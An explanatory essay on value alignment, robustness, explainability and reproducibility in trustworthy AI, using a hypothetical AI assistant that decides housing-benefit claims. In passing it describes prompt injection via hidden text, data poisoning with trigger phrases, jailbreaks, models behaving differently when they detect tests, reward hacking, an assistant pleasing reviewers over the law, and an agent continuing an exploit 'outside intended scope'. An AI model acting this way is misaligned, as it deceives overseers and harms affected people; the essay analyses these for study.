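# Value alignment and the other properties of trustworthy AI: robustness, explainability and reproducibility

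## What do value alignment, robustness, explainability and reproducibility mean?

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that deserves to be relied on because it has certain stated properties. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published many differing lists of these properties. Most include robustness and explainability, and some include reproducibility, while the place of value alignment is less settled. Value alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and actions match stated human intentions or values. Robustness is a system's ability to keep a given property when its inputs or surroundings change. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced an output. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats a run, a training process or a study gets the same result, within stated limits.

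Suppose a municipal office uses an AI assistant to decide housing benefit claims. The assistant reads the application form, payslips and tenancy agreement, grants or refuses the claim, and writes a letter giving the claimant the reasons. Officials check a sample of the decisions.

The officials may trust this assistant whether or not it is trustworthy, because trust is an attitude and trustworthiness depends on what the system is like. An official who signs every refusal unread trusts an assistant that may not deserve it, and a claimant may distrust an assistant that decides well. The official's habit is an example of automation bias, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines as reliance on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny. The difference also affects measurement. *Trustworthy AI* (Li,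 Qi and colleagues, 2021) lists questionnaires about users' satisfaction and trust among the ways of evaluating explanations. Such a questionnaire measures users' attitudes, so a persuasive letter that gives the wrong reasons could score well.

The core of the assistant is a language model, a program that generates text from patterns it has learned from other text. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples that suit the purpose, such as old benefit claims with correct decision letters. In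 preference training, people compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights so that the preferred kinds of answer become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the ratings into a reward, often using a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. The assistant's aim, whatever it turns out to be, results from the texts, examples and ratings that developers choose, and nobody writes it into the assistant as a line of code.

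### Value alignment

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation between two things. A claim that a system is aligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what has to match what. Many papers don't specify this. The literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes absent, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes research on value alignment for rarely defining "values".

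*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, which soon lead to different decisions in a benefits office. If the office instructs its AI assistant to refuse every claim without a payslip, an assistant aligned with that instruction refuses a cleaner whose bankrupt employer can no longer issue one. An assistant aligned with the office's intention, which was to verify income, accepts her bank statements instead. Most researchers agree that excessive literalism is a failure, which favours intentions over instructions, although intentions can also be misinformed or unethical. For example, the office might intend to hold payments down until the end of the budget year, whatever the law provides.

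Preferences are another candidate, and they appeal to engineers because people's choices provide data. The assistant could learn what the officials prefer from thousands of past decisions, but it would also learn their mistakes, including any habit of doubting people from certain streets. Gabriel adds that many different goals can fit the same observed behaviour, so the record alone does not show which goal the officials were pursuing. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have long lived with hardship may ask for less than the law allows them. One could ask instead what people would prefer if they were rational and well informed, but such people may still want to harm somebody. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a view that seems more useful. In this view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about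 values and should not be the target themselves. Preference training relies on this kind of evidence, so a model that satisfies its raters has only met a proxy for their values.

Gabriel's fifth target is a person's interest or well-being. This target would stop the assistant from helping claimants to harm themselves, but it cannot be used to decide a claim, because receiving money she has no right to may well be in a claimant's interest. The remaining target is ethical principles: the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel prefers this target because principles can combine obedience to the office with limits on what the office may ask. It raises two hard questions, which are what principles to use and who has the right to choose them. "Treat like claims alike" and "put the worst-off first" are both respectable principles, but applying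 them to the same applications can produce different rankings. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses "value alignment" only for this ethical level, not for alignment with instructions, intentions or preferences. Other papers use the term for any of these.

Calling a system "aligned" therefore requires saying whose values it is aligned with. The treasurer, the caseworker, the claimant and the company that built the model want different things from the same decision. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether only the user should count, or other affected people too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds the degree of alignment and the standard for judging it, and borrows from economics the model of a principal who delegates work to an agent. Misalignment can arise when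 the principal specifies the objective badly or when one side has information the other lacks, both of which are common in a busy office.

Accounts of alignment differ as much over what has to match the target as over the target itself. Jha and colleagues found three ideals in the literature that are all called alignment. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what we want, and any output short of the most competent one is misaligned, such as a letter with the wrong date. Social judiciousness concerns the deployed system in its setting, so an assistant that follows every rule is still misaligned if its use deepens an existing disadvantage. Takeover avoidance concerns what very capable future systems would optimise for. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts serves task reliability, but people who worry about takeover may object to it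 unless there are specific countermeasures, because it makes systems more competent.

If alignment includes task reliability, so that every error is a misalignment, then alignment is no longer distinct from capability, which is what a system can do at its best. It makes sense to ask whether alignment is a separate property alongside robustness or explainability only if alignment is defined more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

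A single decision doesn't reveal a system's propensity, so we have to distinguish the system's aims from its observed behaviour. An "aim" here is what the system's decisions would consistently bring about across many situations, including untested ones. The word doesn't imply a conscious wish. Suppose one assistant applies the entitlement rules, while another produces whatever decisions the reviewing officials approve. As long as the officials review carefully, both assistants send the same letters, and their decisions differ only in the files that nobody reads.

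According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an overview of AI safety research, some leading systems can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. The evaluation firm Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment, because the model so often remarked that it might be under evaluation.

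Bad outcomes don't settle whether a system is misaligned either. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. In the office, a valid claim might fail because the scanner dropped a page. Intentions can't be observed directly, and people can call almost any harm "unintended" after the event, at which point misalignment just means failure in general. Großmann proposes setting the target beforehand, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. This seems right, but it is demanding, because the office would have to write down what should happen to claims without payslips before the first one arrives. Some cases are clearer. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company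 Hugging Face in 2026. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway, which incompetence does not explain.

### Robustness

The American standards agency NIST takes its definition of robustness from an international standard. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, a robust system maintains its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. The definition doesn't specify what counts as performance. The office may care that the error rate stays low, that the assistant keeps protecting other people's files, or that the reasons in its letters stay accurate.

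Some changes are accidental. For example, a factory closes and hundreds of people apply with severance pay, which rarely appears in the earlier claims the assistant learned from. When the cases in use differ from those in training or testing, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. Li and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose perception has to work at night and in the rain as well as in sunshine. They also include more mundane faults, such as a recognition system that hangs on a very high-resolution image.

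Other changes come from an opponent. A claimant could add a line to the tenancy agreement, in hidden white type, telling the assistant to grant the claim. This is a decision-time attack, which alters the input but not the model. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, the opponent plants examples in the training data so that the finished model responds to a particular pattern, for instance by approving any claim that contains a certain phrase. Jailbreaking, the best-known attack on chat systems, uses prompts that bypass the safeguards and draw out harmful content. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* mentions a 2025 competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use.

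Robustness to accidents and robustness to attacks need different tests. To learn how the assistant handles a new kind of claimant, the office can draw a sample of new claims and count the errors. A low average error rate doesn't protect against an attacker, who searches for the one input on which the assistant fails. Researchers therefore measure resistance to attack by the smallest change to an input that flips the output, or by the attackers' success rate. For some models, they can prove mathematically that no change below a certain size will flip the output. NIST similarly distinguishes resilience, the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, from security, which includes resilience but also covers protection against attacks. Improving one kind of robustness doesn't necessarily improve the other. Li and colleagues point to research in which training against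 attacks lowered accuracy on ordinary test cases.

### Explainability

The claimant who is refused wants to know why, and what she could change. An explanation of the decision should tell her, for example, that her declared income is above the limit. If the assistant were a short decision tree, the explanation would be the path her claim took through it. A neural network has no such readable path, so researchers use post-hoc methods. One method is to build a simple model that imitates the complex one and read the reasons from the simple model. Fidelity is how closely the simple model imitates the complex one.

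A language model can also write out its own reasons, but the letter that gives them is itself an output of the model and may not be faithful. A faithful explanation names what produced the decision. If the postcode was the deciding factor and the letter cites the rent, the letter is unfaithful even if it sounds right. The chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer, may be unfaithful in the same way.

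Understanding the model's internals is a larger task, because it means knowing what the network computes for all claims, including future ones. This matters more to an engineer or an auditor than to the claimant. In 2021 Li and colleagues found no accepted quantitative measure of explainability, only substitutes such as questionnaires or the depth of a decision tree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of general-purpose models as poorly understood.

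Transparency about how people built the system does not require that understanding. For Li and colleagues, it means disclosing information about the system's whole lifecycle: its purpose, data sources, configuration, working conditions, expected use and performance. The office could publish all of this about an assistant even if nobody could explain its individual refusals.

Sources define these terms differently. For NIST, transparency is about what happened in the system, explainability is about how it reached a decision, and interpretability is about why, meaning what the output means to the user. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's inner workings, which is closer to NIST's "explainability".

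### Reproducibility

In the simplest check, the office submits the same file twice and compares the letters. Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the wording will often differ, and the decision may occasionally differ too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent outputs for identical inputs among the shortcomings of current systems. The "stated limits" in the definition set how much difference is acceptable. The office might accept any two letters with the same decision on the same legal ground, or it might require identical text.

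Repeating a training run means building the model again from the same data and settings. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, note that software libraries and graphics processors can introduce randomness, so even a careful second run may yield a somewhat different model. Large models are also hard to repeat because of their scale. Li and colleagues, writing when GPT-3 was new, listed what a repetition would require: the data collection strategy, storage, coordination of many machines, the right hardware and considerable know-how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few outside checkers could pay.

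Reproducibility is a property of studies of a system more than of the system itself. Suppose the supplier reports that the assistant makes fewer errors than the officials. In the terms that Albertoni and colleagues recommend, the finding is repeatable if the supplier's own team obtains it again with the same set-up and data. It is reproducible if independent researchers obtain the same result, or a reasonably close one, with the supplier's set-up and data. It is replicable if they reach consistent conclusions with a different set-up or new data, such as claims from another town. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, defines "reproducibility" in a way that conflicts with this usage.

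Albertoni and colleagues also distinguish reproducing an experiment from corroborating a hypothesis, which takes new evidence. If independent researchers get the same error rate as the supplier, they have confirmed that figure. It is a further hypothesis that a low error rate means the assistant treats claimants as the law intends, and repeating the same test, however exactly, provides no further evidence for it.

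## Where does value alignment stand in lists of trustworthy-AI properties?

The best-known official lists of trustworthy-AI properties don't mention value alignment. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. That year the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles, which it updated in 2024. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. NIST's 2023 framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety,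 security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. NIST is revising the framework, but the October 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* still cites the 2023 version.

Researchers have also written their own lists. Wing (2020), in an essay also called *Trustworthy AI*, takes six properties from older work on computer systems and adds seven for AI, including robustness, explainability and "ethical". Li and colleagues separate technical requirements (robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency and reproducibility) from ethical ones (fairness, privacy and accountability). Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, focuses on fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and a system's ability to report its own uncertainty, and mentions six other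 aspects briefly.

Other lists are specific to language models. *DecodingTrust*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, also has eight headings, which *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) lists as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. *Trustworthy LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues (2023), proposed seven categories. According to *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), these are reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability, robustness and "social norm", meaning that the model reflects commonly shared human values.

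People who study the safety of advanced AI divide the subject differently. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a post in which Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted the problems into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories. CSET defines specification as conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do, and assurance covers people's ability to understand and control the system in operation. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, list robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, meaning the security of the institutions and software around a system. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, name robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE).

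| List | Value alignment | Robustness | Explainability | Reproducibility | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Parts under human agency, fairness and well-being | Item, with safety | Inside transparency | Inside technical robustness | No item for alignment |
| OECD | Parts under human rights and democratic values | Item, with security and safety | Item, with transparency | Absent | No item for alignment |
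| NIST | Parts under validity, safety and fairness | Inside validity and reliability | Item, with interpretability | No item | No item for alignment |
| Wing | Nearest are "reliability" and "ethical" | Item | Item | In a footnote | No item for alignment |
| Li and colleagues | A phrase under accountability | Item | Item | Item | No item for alignment |
| Wang and colleagues (*DecodingTrust*) | Nearest is machine ethics | Three of eight items | Absent | A condition of the study | No item for alignment |
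| TrustLLM | Part of machine ethics | Item | Nearest is transparency, which has no test | Absent | No item for alignment |
| Liu and colleagues | Heading for the whole list; shared values under "social norm" | Item | Item | Nearest is consistency, under reliability | Larger field |
| Cresswell | Purpose of the whole list, and also a minor item | Main item | Main item | Minor item | Goal, and one item among others |
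| DeepMind | Specification | Item | Inside assurance | Absent | One item among equals |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Item | Item | Inside monitoring | Absent | One item among equals |
| Ji and colleagues | Heading for the whole list; moral values under ethicality | Item | Item | Absent | Larger field |

Most of these lists have no item for alignment and put parts of it under other headings. DeepMind's researchers and Hendrycks and colleagues list it as an item equal to the others. Cresswell lists it too, but also treats it as the goal that every item serves. Ji and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat it as a larger field that includes robustness and explainability.

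The headings matter when an office compares suppliers, because similar tests appear under different names. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) places tests of ethics, bias, toxicity and truthfulness under "alignment evaluation", while Wang and colleagues place tests of ethics, bias and toxicity under trustworthiness. One supplier could therefore report good alignment and another could report good trustworthiness based on much the same questions.

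### Two histories

Wing traces the older line of work, trustworthy computing, to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report by the US National Academies, and to a series of research programmes that the National Science Foundation began in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on the subject, which referred to an internal paper with four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. Over two decades "trustworthy" came to mean reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. These properties are desirable in any software, whether or not it learns from data.

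Engineers in this tradition like to prove that a system has a property. They write M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P, such as never freezing while two processes wait for each other. For AI, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data, including data the system has not yet received. She notes that anyone attempting such a proof must assume that P is correct, although the attempt may lead them to revise it. Suppose the benefits office chooses a rule for P that the assistant grants no claim without a payslip. A perfect proof would then guarantee that the assistant refuses the cleaner whose bankrupt employer can't issue one. Alignment research is largely about whether P expresses what people want. People who verify a system take that as given. Wing also doubts that people can express every desirable property formally, and gives ethics and transparency as examples.

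AI ethics supplied most of the remaining items. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a move from ethical principles, such as transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness, to taxonomies of trustworthiness, which it presents as largely the same principles under a new name. Lists of this kind may leave out alignment partly because they mainly concern the conduct of people. The OECD addresses its principles to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who build and run systems. Wing's "ethical" item is about how people collect data and use results. Li and colleagues use the phrase "aligned with human values", but for the duty of those responsible for a system to justify its design and operation. Focusing on people was reasonable when most AI systems sorted images or scored loan applications, because the people in charge plainly made the choices that mattered.

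Research on advanced AI started from systems that pursue objectives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 article by Amodei and colleagues, used a household cleaning robot as an example. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, the article's problems included the difficulty of checking often whether the robot was doing what people wanted, and the difference between its training and the homes where it would work. Hendrycks and colleagues extended that list, choosing problems in which greater capability can be expected to reduce safety and problems likely to become harder within the decade. Alignment fits these criteria well, since a small error in an objective does more damage when a system is better at pursuing it. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly support work on privacy, fairness and ethics, but treat these as related agendas outside their scope. Their four headings therefore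 omit privacy, which nearly every list of trustworthy-AI properties includes.

Language models brought the two lines of research closer together, because both groups of researchers now study the same products. For example, the October 2026 survey mentioned above, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, starts from NIST's characteristics and TrustLLM's dimensions, then creates a group called "behavioral safety and value alignment" and covers machine ethics mainly there.

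### Why reproducibility is often missing

Only Li and colleagues list reproducibility as a separate property. Cresswell mentions it among the further aspects, and the EU group includes it in the requirement for technical robustness. Wing's footnote may explain why others leave it out. She observes that developers may train a model for weeks on clusters of processors, and calls the resulting problem of scientific reproducibility a "meta-issue of trust". In other words, it affects whether people should believe findings about the other properties. Wang and colleagues treat it this way. To make their conclusions reproducible, they tested only the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI published on 1 and 14 March 2023, but they didn't score the models for reproducibility.

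Safety researchers have a different reason to leave reproducibility off their lists. The lists name hazards or research goals, and a result that nobody can repeat isn't dangerous in itself, though it can hide a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before somebody found the flaw. They conclude that safety solutions need the test of time as well as the approval of experts, but their list has no heading for that test.

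Li and colleagues included reproducibility for practical reasons. They wrote for industry when major conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, were introducing reproducibility policies, and they argue that repeating an experiment helps to find unintended bias or a weakness on particular inputs. Cresswell adds that reproducibility allows people to audit a system in use. If a claimant appeals a refusal after six months, an official examining it has to be able to reproduce it. The EU group's placement suits this purpose because the official needs the assistant to behave consistently. It is less suited to establishing whether independent researchers would confirm the supplier's error rate.

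### No item for alignment

An office using the EU group's list can assign each requirement to someone. The data protection officer checks privacy, a statistician compares refusal rates between groups, and a lawyer makes sure claimants can appeal. None of them has to decide which theory of human values the assistant should follow. That is a considerable advantage in a document that many governments have to accept, and it keeps responsibility with people who can be held accountable for a decision.

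Smaller parts are also easier to test. Under "machine ethics", Wang and colleagues first gave the models standard sets of moral questions. They then checked whether the models still recognised wrongdoing when given a jailbreak prompt or an evasive description of the act. Finally, they varied features of the act, such as its severity and whether it harmed the person acting or someone else.

These tests measure moral recognition, which is only part of alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to act morally. The benefits assistant could likewise answer every ethics question correctly and still produce whatever decisions the reviewing officials approve. TrustLLM comes somewhat closer to measuring alignment because, as *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, its machine ethics includes both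 agreement with general ethical standards and how the model behaves in ethical situations.

Lists can also put results with a common cause under separate headings. *DecodingTrust* found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but more easily misled by system prompts, which are instructions that an operator places ahead of a conversation. Some misleading prompts raised the probability of toxic output to almost 100% for both models, from less than 32% on ordinary tasks. GPT-4's greater weakness appears under both toxicity and stereotype bias, and in both cases Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely. The list has no heading that would group these two results. If they are right about the cause, both results concern alignment, because the model followed the operator's instructions at the expense of values that its developers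 also wanted it to keep.

Those models are now outdated. A year later, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) reported that GPT-4 and other prominent models had improved significantly in areas where they had been weak. But jailbreaks were still effective in the 2025 competition mentioned earlier.

The larger danger for the office is that nobody considers the separate findings together. Suppose the assistant has learned to please its reviewers. The statistician finds acceptable refusal rates, the data protection officer finds no leaks, and the lawyer finds a working appeals process. All three reports can be accurate even if nobody has checked for this pattern in the files that officials don't read.

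### One item among equals

Listing value alignment as a separate property means that somebody has to check for it. Hendrycks and colleagues divide alignment into four technical problems. The first is that a good objective may be hard to specify, and the second is that it may be hard for a system to optimise. The third is that a measurable stand-in for the objective may be brittle, so that a system can exploit its errors. For example, a reinforcement learning agent that was supposed to race a boat earned a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The fourth is that pursuing the stand-in may have unintended consequences, as when platforms that maximised clicks left many users addicted.

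Hendrycks and colleagues give the other three headings equal rank with alignment because a good objective isn't enough. A rare event could cause a system with an aligned objective to pursue the wrong goal, attackers could take over the software it runs on, and people would still need to watch for unexpected capabilities. They compare the four areas to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes lie in different places, so that one slice stops what another lets through. For the benefits office, this arrangement is useful in practice because it requires a written account of what the assistant is for, separate from the test results on forged documents and unusual claimants.

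Listing these items under separate headings makes them look more independent than they are. When RLHF uses a second model to stand in for human raters, the main model in effect searches for answers that the second model scores highly, so it can exploit any weakness in the second model to earn reward without behaving well. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore say that progress in robustness is key to preventing this, and that monitoring is needed to catch systems that win approval by deception. If a company assigned the four headings to four teams, its alignment work could fail because of a gap in its robustness work.

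The position of value alignment in a list also matters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats alignment as a part of safety, alongside jailbreaking, while truthfulness, robustness and fairness each have a chapter. The 2026 survey's category "behavioral safety and value alignment" pairs it with preventing unacceptable harm from a system's outputs or actions. Grouping alignment with safety suits a chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, but it suits the benefits assistant less well, because a test for dangerous content would not catch a polite letter that wrongly refuses a valid claim.

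### The goal that the other items serve

Cresswell treats value alignment in one paper both as an overall goal and as one property among several. The abstract presents fairness, privacy, robustness and other properties as aspects of "aligning AI systems with human values", and the introduction makes such alignment the general goal of the field. A few pages later, the paper lists alignment alongside safety and reproducibility among the aspects it mentions only in passing. There, alignment means that an AI agent's objectives and behaviour are consistent with human values and societal goals.

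Cresswell probably uses "alignment" in two senses, because if the word meant the same thing in both places, alignment would be a minor means of achieving alignment. The broad sense covers everything society wants from AI, including privacy and fair treatment, while the narrow sense concerns what a particular agent pursues. Both are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the abstract might think the paper examines alignment in the narrow sense, which is not among the five aspects it compares in detail.

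The difference also affects how developers would choose between systems. Cresswell suggests representing a system as a point in an N-dimensional space ℝᴺ, whose coordinates are its scores on each aspect and on usefulness. Developers would look for the Pareto frontier, the set of points at which no score can rise without another falling. If alignment is one of the coordinates, the frontier may include a system with excellent explanations and poor alignment. If alignment is the goal, it has no coordinate and is instead the reason to prefer one point on the frontier to another.

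Cresswell documents conflicts between every pair of the five main aspects. For example, a more detailed letter to a claimant may reveal private information about someone else in her household. Cresswell advises practitioners to work with users and the people the system affects to rank the aspects by importance before development. A shared goal gives them a basis for this ranking, which a list of properties alone does not.

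The weakness of mentioning alignment only as a goal in a list's preamble is that it gets no score. People who test the assistant will measure fairness, privacy and the other aspects, and high scores on all of them can easily be mistaken for evidence that it serves human values. Yet an assistant could protect privacy, treat groups equally, resist attacks and report its uncertainty honestly while working to hold payments down until the end of the budget year. Explainability might help to expose this, and *Usable XAI* (2024) regards it both as an aspect of trustworthiness and as a tool for examining other aspects. But somebody would have to use it to check alignment, and under such a list nobody is responsible for doing so.

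### The larger field

Ji and colleagues describe their four principles in two ways that don't quite agree. They call the principles characteristics that an aligned system should possess, which implies that a system without robustness falls short of alignment. They also call them "intermediate objectives in service of alignment", which would allow a system to be aligned without one of them if its developers found another way to align it. The survey's classification of research fits the first description better. Ji and colleagues classify training against attacks as alignment research whose main objective is robustness. In their classification, RLHF serves mainly controllability and ethicality, with robustness as a secondary objective. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, serves mainly robustness and ethicality.

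There is a good argument for defining alignment this broadly. A model that refuses harmful requests only until somebody finds the right jailbreak doesn't behave as its developers intended. Ji and colleagues therefore want a system to keep the correct objective under new conditions, as well as its capabilities. They include interpretability because a dishonest system could mislead people who test only its behaviour. Building a system that does what people want in actual use requires all of this research, whatever it is called.

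Liu and colleagues go further. *Towards Trustworthy AI* presents their seven categories, from reliability to robustness, as requirements of alignment, so that alignment includes almost everything that trustworthiness does. An overall alignment score based on these categories could rise because the benefits assistant had become better at reading blurred scans. The office could not tell from that score whether the assistant applies the law or tries to please its reviewers, which is the usual question about alignment.

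Value alignment in the moral sense is only one part of the larger field. Ji and colleagues connect it with ethicality, the principle that a system should respect human norms and values. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts their scheme with work that treats robustness and monitoring as separate safety problems. Whether robustness research counts as alignment research therefore depends on the survey, although there is no disagreement about what the research involves.

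Although alignment is a large field, its four principles do not include privacy or reproducibility. Ji and colleagues place malicious use on the field's boundary, because a system that carries out a criminal's intentions is aligned with its user but may still seriously threaten everyone else. For example, a model might help a fraudster forge payslips for the benefits office. They argue that in such cases policies must ensure alignment with the public interest, and concede that the line between alignment and AI safety in general has become blurred.

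## Can a system have one of these properties without the others?

Two properties are logically independent if a system could have either one without the other. To show this, it's enough to describe such systems without contradiction. Finding out how often the properties occur together in real systems requires statistics on test scores. Li and colleagues mean this second, practical relationship when they call their requirements "not orthogonal", since some of them are closely correlated and others hinder each other. Correlated properties can still be logically independent. For example, height and weight are correlated, but some tall people weigh little.

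### A measure of acceptable behaviour

Let v(x, y) be 1 if action y is acceptable in case x, and 0 if it isn't. For the benefits assistant, x is a claim and y is the decision to grant or refuse it. If P stands for ordinary claims, then

A(P) = the average of v(x, y) over claims x drawn from P, where y is the assistant's decision on x.

An assistant that decides 970 of 1,000 ordinary claims acceptably has an A(P) of about 0.97. To measure robust alignment, the office lists conditions, such as ordinary claims, unusually worded claims and blurred scans, and works out A(Q) for each condition Q. Robust alignment is the lowest of these values.

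If ordinary claims are one of the conditions, robust alignment can't be higher than A(P). *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) derives a similar result in formal logic, that robust classification implies correct classification of undisturbed inputs. Using the worst result instead of the average also matches how researchers usually model attacks. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021), for example, the error on an input is the largest error over a stated set of small changes to it. An office that worries about attackers should therefore include a condition in which somebody has rewritten each claim in the most misleading way.

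An assistant with a high average can still fail on most claims of one kind. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unusually worded, and the assistant makes 30 errors, all of them on those 50. Its average is 0.97, but it decides only 20 of the 50 unusual claims acceptably, so A(Q) for them is 0.40. If the average over the mixture were exactly 1, the assistant would make no errors on it and would be robust to any change in the mixture's proportions, though still not to kinds of claims that never appear in it.

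These measures leave out the aims behind the behaviour. A wrong refusal counts as 0 whether the assistant misread a payslip or was working to reduce spending, and a correct decision counts as 1 even if the assistant only produces what its reviewers will approve. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a finite set of behavioural tests can't uniquely identify a system's underlying alignment if the system can respond to signs that it is being tested. Testing under more conditions helps, because different aims eventually lead to different decisions, but nobody can list every condition. The measures also don't account for severity. A wrong refusal that leads to an eviction counts the same as one that delays a small payment.

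### Three benefits assistants

The brittle assistant decides 970 of 1,000 ordinary claims acceptably, but only 700 of 1,000 unusually worded ones. Its robust alignment over these two conditions is 0.70. Perhaps it learned from claims written in official language and doesn't recognise "they let me go in March" as a statement about unemployment. If so, its aim may be exactly what the office wants. Whether a real failure under new conditions is also a failure of alignment depends on its cause.

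The cost-cutting assistant puts saving money above claimants' legal entitlement. In its simplest form it refuses every claim. Because 600 of every 1,000 claims fail the legal requirements however they are worded, it scores 0.60 under both conditions. Its letters state truthfully that it refused the claim to save the office money, and it gives the same decision and the same letter whenever an official resubmits a file. This assistant is explainable, reproducible and unaffected by wording, but it wrongly refuses 400 of every 1,000 claimants.

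These two assistants show that "robust" can mean two things. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as stability, meaning that stated changes to one thing don't alter another by more than a stated tolerance. Suppose the office tolerates a difference of 0.05 in the share of acceptable decisions. The brittle assistant fails because its share falls by 0.27, and the cost-cutting assistant passes because its share doesn't fall at all. Yet the brittle assistant has the higher robust alignment, 0.70 against 0.60. Only stability is independent of alignment, because a system can be equally bad everywhere, while robust alignment is itself a level of acceptable behaviour. A supplier who advertises a "robust" assistant should say which meaning they intend.

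The inconsistent assistant errs in 50 of 1,000 claims on each run, but in a different 50 each time. A(P) is 0.95 on both runs, so the supplier's finding about the error rate is perfectly reproducible. The individual decisions are not: 50 wrong decisions become right and 50 right ones become wrong, so 100 claimants get a different answer. (If the errors fell at random, two or three claims would go wrong both times and about 95 decisions would change.)

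Another assistant might get the same 50 claims wrong every time. It would have the same A(P) and be perfectly reproducible, but it would be worse for those 50 claimants, because rerunning their claims would never correct the errors. With the inconsistent assistant, the office could run each claim three times and take the majority decision, which would remove every error as long as no claim went wrong twice.

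The remaining combination is alignment without explainability. Suppose the inconsistent assistant sends no reasons and nobody can work out how its network reaches a decision. A(P) is still 0.95, because v measures only whether the office should have granted the claim.

### Why the properties come apart

A system can have one of these properties without the others because each concerns something different. Alignment concerns what a system aims at, while robustness concerns the range of conditions under which something stays the same. Explainability concerns what observers can learn about the system, and reproducibility concerns what happens when people repeat a process or check a finding.

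Each property can therefore change while the assistant's weights stay the same. If parliament raises the income limit, an assistant that still applies the old limit becomes less aligned with the law. If researchers invent a better tool for examining neural networks, the same assistant becomes more explainable. If the supplier deletes the training data, nobody can repeat the training run.

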